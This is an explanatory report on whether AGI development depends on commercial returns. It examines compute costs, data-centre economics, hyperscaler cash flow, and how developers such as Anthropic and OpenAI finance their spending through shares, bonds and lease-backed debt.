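# Commercial Returns and the Funding of AGI Development

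## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Several private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it with money from investors, lenders, parent companies and customers. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of how countries get access to the most capable models. A developer's biggest expense is usually compute, the computing power it uses to train, test and run its models.

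If private money pays for the work, a lack of profit might end it. The argument for that conclusion has six steps:

1. Private companies pay for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.
2. Further progress needs rapidly growing amounts of capital.
3. Investors supply the capital because they expect a return on it.
4. If the returns fail to come, investors will withdraw the capital.
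5. With less capital, progress towards AGI will slow down.
6. Only governments could then fill the gap.

Together, the six steps imply that if AI does not earn commercial returns, AGI development will either stall or continue at public expense. The argument is conditional, so a person could accept all six steps and still expect AI companies to grow very rich.

### Facts and predictions

Step 1 is a fact about the present, while step 2 combines a fact about the past with a prediction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to write, put the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. It estimated that a frontier training run already cost about $500 million in compute, and that the next generation would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The claim that progress must keep getting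 more expensive at that rate is an extrapolation.

The investments in step 3 are on record, but the motive for them is less clear. Amazon, for instance, sells computing to the developers it invests in, so it can earn something from them even if its shares in them do poorly. The last three steps are predictions, and step 6 is the most open to challenge because it includes the word "only". *Sovereign by necessity?* describes frontier developers as commercially fragile and highly dependent on market confidence, which supports step 4. But it also predicts that a failed developer would probably find a buyer, and that the developer's running costs and pace of development would then change. This bears on step 6, because the buyer could be a rich company rather than a government.

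The conclusion depends on every step, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If someone gave each of steps 2 to 6 an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps hold, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance (0.8^5). Without step 6, the argument still supports the more modest conclusion that if returns fail, AGI comes later than it otherwise would.

Bengio and colleagues make a case close to this modest version. They call the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres a bet on uncertain returns, since many businesses were struggling to adopt AI and consumers' trust in it was low. If the investments fail to generate revenue, they write, companies "may sharply reduce scaling investments". The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially. Progress would also slow, and it would depend more on algorithmic improvements, which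 give better models from the same compute. They make no claim there about governments stepping in.

Their review also sets out four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Investment is a factor in the two with the least progress. In the scenario where progress slows, developers find it harder to keep scaling because investors see lower returns. In the one where progress stalls, a significant drop in investment is one of several possible causes, along with diminishing returns from larger training runs and a lack of new algorithmic ideas, so progress could stall even if investors were still willing to pay.

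*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on whether cheap models can catch up with expensive ones, adds a consequence that the six steps leave out. It says that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost. If revenue falls short, the gap in compute between the leaders and everyone else may shrink. The shortfall would then hurt the richest developers somewhat more than the field as a whole.

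### The same worry in 2018

Eight years ago some investors held nearly the reverse view, that governments would have to pay first and private money would follow. They expressed it at the Human-Level AI Conference in Prague, which GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* page dates to August 2018. GoodAI, an AI research company, was the local host, and the programme included a panel on investing in AGI. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* covered the panel the following week.

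The six investors on the panel agreed that venture capitalists want to make a profit within five to ten years. AGI looked much further away. "Investors only fund something when they see the end of the tunnel," said Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe. Jakub Kotowski, who led AI work at MSD Global Software Engineering, thought the wait was too long and too uncertain even for companies the size of Google and IBM. The panel wanted governments to fund the early research, after which private investors could fund whatever looked viable. None could say how governments should do this, though some suggested giving the public money to private managers such as themselves. Futurism advised readers to be skeptical of that idea.

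Others at the conference were more optimistic about the timing. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that 37% of attendees polled expected human-level AI within ten years.

The panel was wrong about who would pay. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, moved to a "capped-profit" form that let investors earn a limited return. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) links this change to the lack of any clear business model for AGI. Developers then found that they could sell the models they built along the way. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public (reported in Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The share sale raised $81 billion in November 2026. The panellists' premise about investors' patience may still have been right,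 but they missed that a company could earn money from the attempt long before it reached AGI.

Their worry has returned in a new form at OpenAI. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) reports that the company ended November 2026 with annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. Landymore also cites a report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. This illustrates the link between steps 3 and 4 in one company, but it is poor evidence for the whole field, because investors put four times that amount into Anthropic in the same season. They seem to have been choosing between developers, with few leaving AI.

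### The companies and the money that passes between them

Four kinds of company matter to the argument. Independent developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, sell access to them and raise outside capital to cover costs that sales don't. Hyperscalers are the large cloud companies that own most data centres: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Some of them also train frontier models. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, depends on its parent company's budget, while OpenAI depends on funding rounds. Chip makers such as Nvidia and Broadcom supply the hardware. Cloud landlords such as Nscale and Lambda fill data centres with chips and rent them out. SpaceX has also become a cloud landlord, with agreements to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity to Anthropic.

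In the simplest case, customers pay a developer, the developer pays a hyperscaler or landlord for compute, and the compute supplier pays a chip maker. In practice, a good deal of the money also flows back. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a $110 billion funding round, in which Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank put in $30 billion each. Under the same deal, OpenAI expanded an existing agreement to buy computing from Amazon by $100 billion over eight years.

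Anthropic's arrangements are at least as complicated. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors at the same time. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and also lends it the rent. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can pay its quarterly fees in notes, a form of debt, with the interest added to the amount it owes.

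The contract with Google comes close to making step 4 a contractual term. Zinner (2026) gives the details in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until the end of 2030. Google may defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic must spend at least about $114.5 billion on Google's computing by July 2033, "regardless of actual usage". Weak sales could therefore delay that money without reducing what Anthropic owes. They would also hurt Google, because its shares in Anthropic could lose value and Anthropic might be less able to pay for computing.

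### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ, and the differences can move a forecast by years. A common definition, which appeared in Time, is machines that can learn and perform "any cognitive task that a human can". This report uses a looser one, machines that can do "nearly all the cognitive work that people can do". Under the stricter definition, a single task that machines couldn't do would be enough to postpone AGI. Under either definition, a model that excels in one field can still fall short of AGI if it fails at ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues reported that by February 2026 leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Current models already prove major open theorems. But Bengio and colleagues called AI's abilities "jagged" because systems that did well on hard problems still failed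 at some seemingly simple ones.

Companies have tied large payments to the term "AGI". iClarified (2026) explained that Microsoft's rights under its partnership with OpenAI used to depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which an independent panel would have decided. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the two companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI still stood. In April they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison read as the end of the AGI clause.

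Amazon's deal may contain something similar. $35 billion of its $50 billion for OpenAI was to come later, and press reports said that an AGI milestone or a stock market listing might trigger it. GeekWire found both a listing trigger and a milestone trigger in the filings, but the companies had blacked out the definition of the milestone, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns AGI.

### Compute and cash

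Developers use compute for inference and for R&D. Inference means running a trained model, mostly to serve customers, and it brings in money at once. R&D compute goes into experiments and training new models, and it pays off only if the next model sells. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development.

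Lantern, a small developer invented to illustrate the accounting terms, collects $100 million from customers in a year. It spends $25 million on inference, $35 million on R&D compute, and $20 million on staff and everything else. For its next model, it also needs extra servers, which it can buy for $50 million or rent for five years at $15 million a year.

| $ million, first year | Lantern buys the servers | Lantern rents the servers |
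|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers | 100 | 100 |
| Inference, R&D compute, staff and other costs | 80 | 80 |
| Rent for the extra servers | 0 | 15 |
| Operating cash flow | 20 | 5 |
| Capital expenditure | 50 | 0 |
| Free cash flow | −30 | 5 |
| Rent still owed for later years | 0 | 60 |

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before investment spending. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. If Lantern buys its servers, it needs $30 million from investors, lenders or savings. If it rents the same servers, it seems to support itself, but it owes another $60 million whether or not its customers stay.

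Anthropic has so far looked more like the version of Lantern that rents. In the first half of 2026, its operating cash flow was $3.93 billion and its capex was $482 million, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. But Tully also counted $630 billion of contracts for computing services and equipment, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Because free cash flow leaves out such future commitments, it can make a developer that rents look less dependent on future revenue than it is.

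Annualized revenue also needs care. If Lantern grew through the year and took in $12 million in December, its annualized revenue was $144 million, though it collected only $100 million that year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Four such quarters would make $68 billion, but the company had booked only about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year. According to Landymore, OpenAI calculates its annualized figure by combining income from active subscriptions with a projection, based on recent usage, of how much customers will use its products over a year.

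## What frontier AI development costs

The cost of frontier AI may mean the price of one training run, one developer's yearly compute bill, or the world's yearly spending on AI data centres. These figures range from about half a billion dollars to about a trillion. Adding them together would count some money twice, because a developer's compute bill includes its training runs, and much of that bill is rent for data centres that another company paid to build.

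### One training run

A training run is the computation that produces a new model. Bengio and colleagues' estimate of about $500 million for a frontier run covers only the compute. The compute used in the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. However, data on closed models is limited after early 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If so, the cost of the largest runs grows roughly three- to fourfold a year.

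A company could not reach the frontier simply by spending $500 million, because researchers have to find out what to train before they train it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Other developers show the same pattern.

### A developer's yearly bill

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI started from a higher level, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion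 on compute in 2026. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Compute spending, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 18.8 (January to September) |
| OpenAI | no figure | 6.8 | 16.3 | about 50 (planned) |

If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, its 2026 total will be about $29 billion, a little over four times its 2025 total.

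Spending has probably grown faster than the compute it buys. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, went on short-term commitments, which cost much more than comparable multi-year contracts. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its dedicated data centres open, so some of the increase may be temporary.

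Other costs are smaller. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter, which makes compute about 57% of the total. Staff cost $1.7 billion, including $1.1 billion in stock, so a developer could not quickly save a lot of cash by cutting salaries.

Rijo reported that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure over the next two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about $45 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic spends now. Payments will probably be higher in the early years because some of the largest contracts are much shorter than 20 years.

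### How much of the bill pays for progress

Only R&D compute goes directly into better models. Outsiders know less about how developers divide their compute than about how much they buy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the public needs to track.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI divided its compute spending about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. An even split of its $16.3 billion bill would put about $8 billion into each. Anthropic gave R&D a larger share in 2025, about 60%, spending $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's breakdown.

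The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to R&D then rose further, even as its sales grew rapidly. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) put the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion and estimated that less than a third of it went on serving customers. This fits the $2.4 billion that Kahn reported for serving customers, which would be 27% of the bill. Most of the remaining $6.5 billion or so was for R&D, so Anthropic probably spent more on R&D compute in those six months than in the whole of 2025. Kahn's $9.7 billion figure for R&D is larger than the entire compute bill, so it probably includes some other costs, such as researchers' pay.

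Differences in bookkeeping explain part of the gap between the two companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, so its figures probably leave it out. Epoch AI thinks this compute could have been as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. If all of it were added to OpenAI's total as inference, R&D's share would fall from about 50% to about 40%.

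A developer can also move chips from serving customers to research, giving up the revenue those customers bring in. A company that splits its chips evenly between the two could double its R&D compute by moving all of them to research, but only once. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year gets the same doubling from six months of ordinary growth.

### The world's spending on data centres

Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce for nine large cloud companies, five American and four Chinese. TrendForce expects their combined capital expenditure to rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026, then about 60% to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. It had earlier forecast 50% growth for 2027.

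This is an imperfect measure of AI spending. It includes other things the nine companies build, such as Amazon's warehouses, and it omits SpaceX and the smaller cloud providers. But Epoch AI reached a similar total with a different method. It expected AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, which is almost 1% of annual world output.

OpenAI and Anthropic will together pay roughly $80 billion for compute in 2026, about a twelfth of the nine companies' capex. They use a larger share of the world's chips than that, because the capex pays for many years of use and the $80 billion pays for only one.

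### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures AI data centres by the electrical power they can draw. One gigawatt can power roughly 800,000 average American homes. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Epoch AI's cost model describes a site that a US hyperscaler owns, connects to the public grid and fills with Nvidia GB200 servers. To compare one-off costs with running costs, the model converts each purchase into a yearly charge for depreciation and the cost of capital. This charge is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking, and 13% for the facility, which lasts longer. The site costs $8.5 billion a year, including running costs.

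We can use these numbers to work out roughly how much of the $38 billion goes to servers and networking. If that amount is S billion dollars, then 0.24 × S + 0.13 × (38 − S) = 8.5 − 0.9, so S is about 24. The electricity bill follows from three other assumptions: a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity, and an extra 14% for cooling and other overheads.

| One gigawatt | Up front, $ billion | Yearly cost, $ billion | Share of yearly cost |
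|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 24 | 5.8 | 68% |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment and outside connections | 14 | 1.8 | 21% |
| Electricity | – | 0.6 | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water | – | 0.3 | 4% |
| Total | 38 | 8.5 | 100% |

Servers, excluding networking, make up 60% of the yearly cost. Electricity costs far less, but the equipment that delivers it is expensive. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* includes a breakdown by the broker Bernstein, which put generators and turbines at about 6% of total spending, transformers at 5% and backup power supplies at 4%. Together, these would cost nearly $6 billion on a $38 billion site.

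Newer servers cost more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by the chairman of Foxconn, a large electronics manufacturer, for Nvidia's next generation of chips. A one-gigawatt site would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion of servers, which leaves about $15 billion for everything else. The typical figure in Epoch AI's database of large data centres falls in between, at $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the rest. Costs other than hardware hardly change between estimates, so hardware accounts for nearly all of the difference. Newer servers also do more computing per gigawatt, so a higher price per gigawatt doesn't mean that compute is getting more expensive.

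Actual deals imply costs in the same range. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips for Anthropic, and $15.2 billion of debt, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres to house them. A building may cost more than the debt on it, so $38 billion could be somewhat low for a site under construction now.

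These figures can change a good deal depending on what the gigawatt covers and how long the hardware lasts. The $44 billion total in Epoch AI's database is for a gigawatt of server power, and the cost is closer to $30 billion if the gigawatt also has to run the cooling and everything else on site. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if servers last only three years, and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

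### How long developers can outgrow the industry

A developer whose compute grows faster than the world's takes a rising share of the total, which can't continue forever. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how long it could last.

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. If a chip takes three months to start running after it is sold, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million between them. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, but they used much of it for cloud customers and for choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI guessed that about half of the two companies' compute went to their frontier AI work. On these estimates, the five developers together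 used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably ran smaller developers' models, openly available models, and AI for uses such as biology and robotics.

Epoch AI's more careful estimates from September add up to about 6.1 million H100s for the five, or 38% of 16 million. If chips take six months to install, only about 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that the five's share was under half.

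As long as there is room to do so, a developer can grow by taking over compute that someone else was using. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. The deal gave Anthropic much more compute without increasing the world's total.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total and kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the total kept tripling, their share would grow by a factor of 4/3 each year. It would reach 41% after two and a half years, 84% after five, and 100% after about five years and seven months.

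From then on, their compute could grow fourfold a year only if the world's did. In 2025 the world's compute tripled while the hyperscalers' capex grew by 70%. If compute kept outpacing capex by the same ratio, fourfold growth in compute would require capex to grow about 2.3-fold a year (1.7 × 4/3). If the only gain came from chips getting 30% more cost-effective each year, capex would have to grow 3.1-fold (4/1.3). Epoch AI says only that capex would have to more than double each year. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring capex to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of the world's present output. Starting from TrendForce's forecast of $1.5 trillion for 2027, it would reach $12 trillion. Epoch AI concluded that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

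Step 2 of the argument about commercial returns therefore requires more later than it does now. For the next few years, a leading developer can keep up its pace if it can outbid other users of compute. After that, it will also need investors across the industry to more than double their spending every year.

### What would make the calculation wrong

The result is very sensitive to the two growth rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, less than the threefold growth in the May calculation. The leaders may slow down too. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implied that its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold, and its revenue has since flattened.

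| Yearly growth: two leaders / world | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years | Room runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× / 3× | 41% | 84% | 5.6 years |
| 4× / 2.6× | 59% | over 100% (impossible) | 3.7 years |
| 3× / 2.6× | 29% | 41% | 11 years |

The calculation also treats the two growth rates as independent, but the leaders are part of the world total. If they hold 20% and grow fourfold a year while the total triples, everyone else must be growing 2.75-fold. If both groups continued at those rates, the leaders would hold 62% after five years rather than 84%, and the world total would by then be growing about 3.5-fold a year. The leaders could still increase their share, but capex would have to accelerate well before that share approached 100%.

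The two leaders may have less room to expand their compute than it appears, because long contracts tie up much of the world's supply and Google and Meta need a lot of theirs for profitable businesses. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX also want more compute for their own models. If these three grow as fast as the two leaders, the available compute will run out sooner.

Faster building would push the limit back. Epoch AI assumed in its calculation that hyperscaler capex would grow by about 70% in 2026, while TrendForce now expects the nine companies' spending to more than double. How much compute the extra spending will add is uncertain, because chips take months to install and their parts may cost more. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026.

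Progress may also need less compute than the calculation assumes. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer that can serve the same customers with fewer chips can give the spare ones to researchers. Even if capital spending stopped growing, companies would still add new and better chips every year, so Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop abruptly when the leading companies run out of room to grow.

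## How the spending is financed

Companies pay for AI development from four main sources, and weak AI revenue would affect each differently. Hyperscalers spend profits from their older businesses, which they don't have to repay. Companies also sell new shares, whose buyers have no right to repayment. They must repay the ordinary bonds they sell, but can use any of their earnings to do so. The fourth source is loans secured by an AI lease, whose repayment depends mainly on rent from one AI developer.

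### Profits from older businesses

Until about the start of 2025, the hyperscalers paid for nearly all their capex from the cash they earned, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). Meta is the clearest example. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026), and advertisers pay for space on Facebook and Instagram whether or not anyone pays for Meta's AI models.

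If the spending doesn't pay off, the loss falls on the hyperscaler's existing shareholders, who have gone without the dividends and share buybacks the cash could have funded. No lender can ask for the money back, so a hyperscaler can keep spending through several years of poor returns if its shareholders tolerate it. This source of funding therefore fits step 4 of the argument less well than the others do.

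Even this money depends partly on AI. Amazon's cloud business earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating income in the third quarter (Amazon, 2026), and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. FactSet saw a similar reliance on these two developers across the hyperscalers. AI may also take business away from older products. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026 but only 12% in the third. Some investors feared that AI had caused the slowdown.

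Reported profits can be a poor guide to how much a company can spend. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion, but this included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Operating cash flow is a better measure of what a company can afford without outside money, because a rise in the value of a stake doesn't provide cash to buy servers.

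### When spending overtook cash

In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated when the hyperscalers' capex would exceed their operating cash flow. It added up the quarterly figures that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle reported in their filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, then fitted one exponential trend to total capex and another to total operating cash flow.

Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so capex as a share of operating cash flow was rising about 38% a year (1.70 / 1.23 = 1.38). At that rate, companies spending 80% of their combined operating cash flow on capex would be spending all of it about eight months later. Epoch AI's two trend lines cross around the third quarter of 2026, when the five companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero.

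The companies' positions differed widely. The table compares Epoch AI's prediction for each company with that company's later or most recent figures, including Oracle and Microsoft figures from The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026).

| Company | Predicted crossing | Reported figures |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Capex was 174% of operating cash flow in the year to May 2026 |
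| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Free cash flow of −$42.4 billion in the year to September 2026 |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | Free cash flow of −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and −$9.1 billion in the third |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Free cash flow of −$2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Capital spending of $37.5 billion, including finance leases, against operating cash flow of $35.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 |

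The group's combined free cash flow almost certainly turned negative by the third quarter. Amazon's capex that quarter was $75.9 billion, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. Its operating cash flow had averaged $42 billion a quarter over the previous 12 months, so it was probably about $34 billion short. Adding Alphabet and Meta brings the shortfall to about $45 billion. To keep the group's total above zero, Microsoft would have needed more than $45 billion in free cash flow, plus enough to cover any deficit at Oracle. Microsoft's entire operating cash flow in the last quarter of 2025 was less than that.

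Alphabet and Meta went into cash deficit well ahead of their trends, but one-off causes may explain part of this. Much of Alphabet's deficit came from working capital, the money tied up in things like unpaid bills and inventory. Changes in working capital used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Without that $21.2 billion swing, Alphabet would have had a surplus, and it still had one of $19.7 billion over the full 12 months. Meta's expenses included a $9.9 billion legal settlement, though it may have paid some of that in another quarter. Meta also subtracts some lease payments when it calculates free cash flow, while Epoch AI does not.

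Epoch AI's method has several limits. Starting the cash flow trend at a different date can move the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and adjusting for seasonal variation delays it by about a quarter. The method also leaves out most of the cost of finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, because a company pays little cash when it signs one. This understates Microsoft's spending the most, since it uses these leases more than the others do. Finally, Epoch AI extended past trends without modelling whether the new data centres would earn enough to speed up cash flow growth.

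Amazon's operating cash flow grew 29% in the year to September, faster than the earlier trend for the five companies as a group. But spending accelerated too, and Alphabet's capex in the third quarter was 114% higher than a year before. The Next Web cites a Reuters analysis in which the five companies' yearly capex rises by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their operating cash flow rises by about $340 billion.

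These companies can be profitable while their free cash flow is negative because they pay for a server upfront but spread its cost over several years in their accounts. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation, so it could report a large profit while spending more cash than it brought in.

Investors still reacted badly. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when it published its results, and Amazon's fell 7% (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Neither company cut its plans. Amazon still expected to spend $220 billion in 2026 and "significantly" more in 2027, and Alphabet expected its capex to rise from $200 billion to $300 billion. Step 3 of the argument is more accurate than it used to be, because plans of this size mean the hyperscalers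 now need outside investors as well as patient shareholders.

### New shares

Alphabet was the first to raise money from shareholders on a large scale. In June 2026 it announced an $80 billion share sale, and a day later it increased the amount to $84.75 billion. FactSet called this the largest share sale by a listed company.

A little over half of the money, $44.75 billion, was for general purposes such as AI capex. This included $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet set aside the other $40 billion for a programme of gradual share sales, mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards. The programme also helps pay for data centres indirectly, because Alphabet can keep cash it would otherwise have spent on those taxes.

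In the third quarter Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of bonds, more than four times what it needed to cover its negative free cash flow. It bought back no shares. FactSet suggested that one reason to raise money early was that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to go public soon and would compete for the same investors. Meta may follow Alphabet, as it plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment.

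The $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its public offering would pay for about two years of compute at the rate it was spending in the third quarter.

People who buy new shares bear the loss if AI revenue is lower than expected. Anthropic doesn't owe them interest or repayment, so a falling share price wouldn't reduce its cash. But if the price halved, Anthropic would have to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount, and existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

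A buyer of Alphabet's shares takes much less AI risk than a buyer of Anthropic's, because Alphabet also owns Google Search and YouTube. Investors' willingness to buy shares in an independent developer depends almost entirely on what they expect from AI. It can also vary a lot between developers, as OpenAI's trouble raising money in late 2026 shows.

### Ordinary bonds

The hyperscalers have borrowed more than they have raised by selling shares. FactSet found that their new debt rose from 9% of capex in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the 12 months before June 2026. Their capex over roughly the same 12 months was about $490 billion, so they added roughly $157 billion of debt. Their total debt reached about $700 billion.

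A bondholder gets a fixed rate of interest and doesn't share in any profits from AI. In return, the company must pay bondholders before shareholders receive anything. If Alphabet's AI spending were wasted, its shareholders would lose first, and bondholders would lose only if the rest of the company couldn't cover the debt. That looks unlikely for most of the group. FactSet reported that four of the five companies had debt of around one year's earnings or less, before interest, tax and depreciation.

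Oracle is the exception, having borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI. In July 2026 S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, citing rising capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Oracle's bonds are legally ordinary bonds, but their holders take on a good deal of OpenAI's risk.

There were also small signs that lenders' demand has limits. When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in mid-2026, investors ordered about 2.5 times that amount, down from 3.2 times the amount on offer in its March sale.

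The debt figures leave out large commitments to future payments. A hyperscaler can agree to rent a data centre that another company builds with borrowed money, and the rent does not appear as a liability on the hyperscaler's balance sheet until the lease begins. FactSet put these lease commitments at about $820 billion across the five companies. Oracle's run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times one year's planned capex. Contracts to buy equipment and energy add to these totals. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet alone had $1.08 trillion of commitments of various kinds, some extending past 2031.

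### Debt secured on AI leases

A young developer can't borrow as cheaply as Alphabet. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue in November 2025, when it announced plans to invest $50 billion in US data centres and equipment. Lenders had little evidence of how it would cope with a bad year. Its suppliers helped by promising to cover part of any losses the lenders suffered, which is known as a backstop.

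The largest of these deals raised $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Epoch AI traced how it works:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company called AI XPV Platform borrows the money to buy them. It is a special purpose vehicle, meaning a company set up for one transaction, so lenders can see exactly which payments and equipment stand behind their loans.
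3. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lending, along with Blackstone and several global banks. They hand over the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.
4. AI XPV Platform buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic.
5. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.
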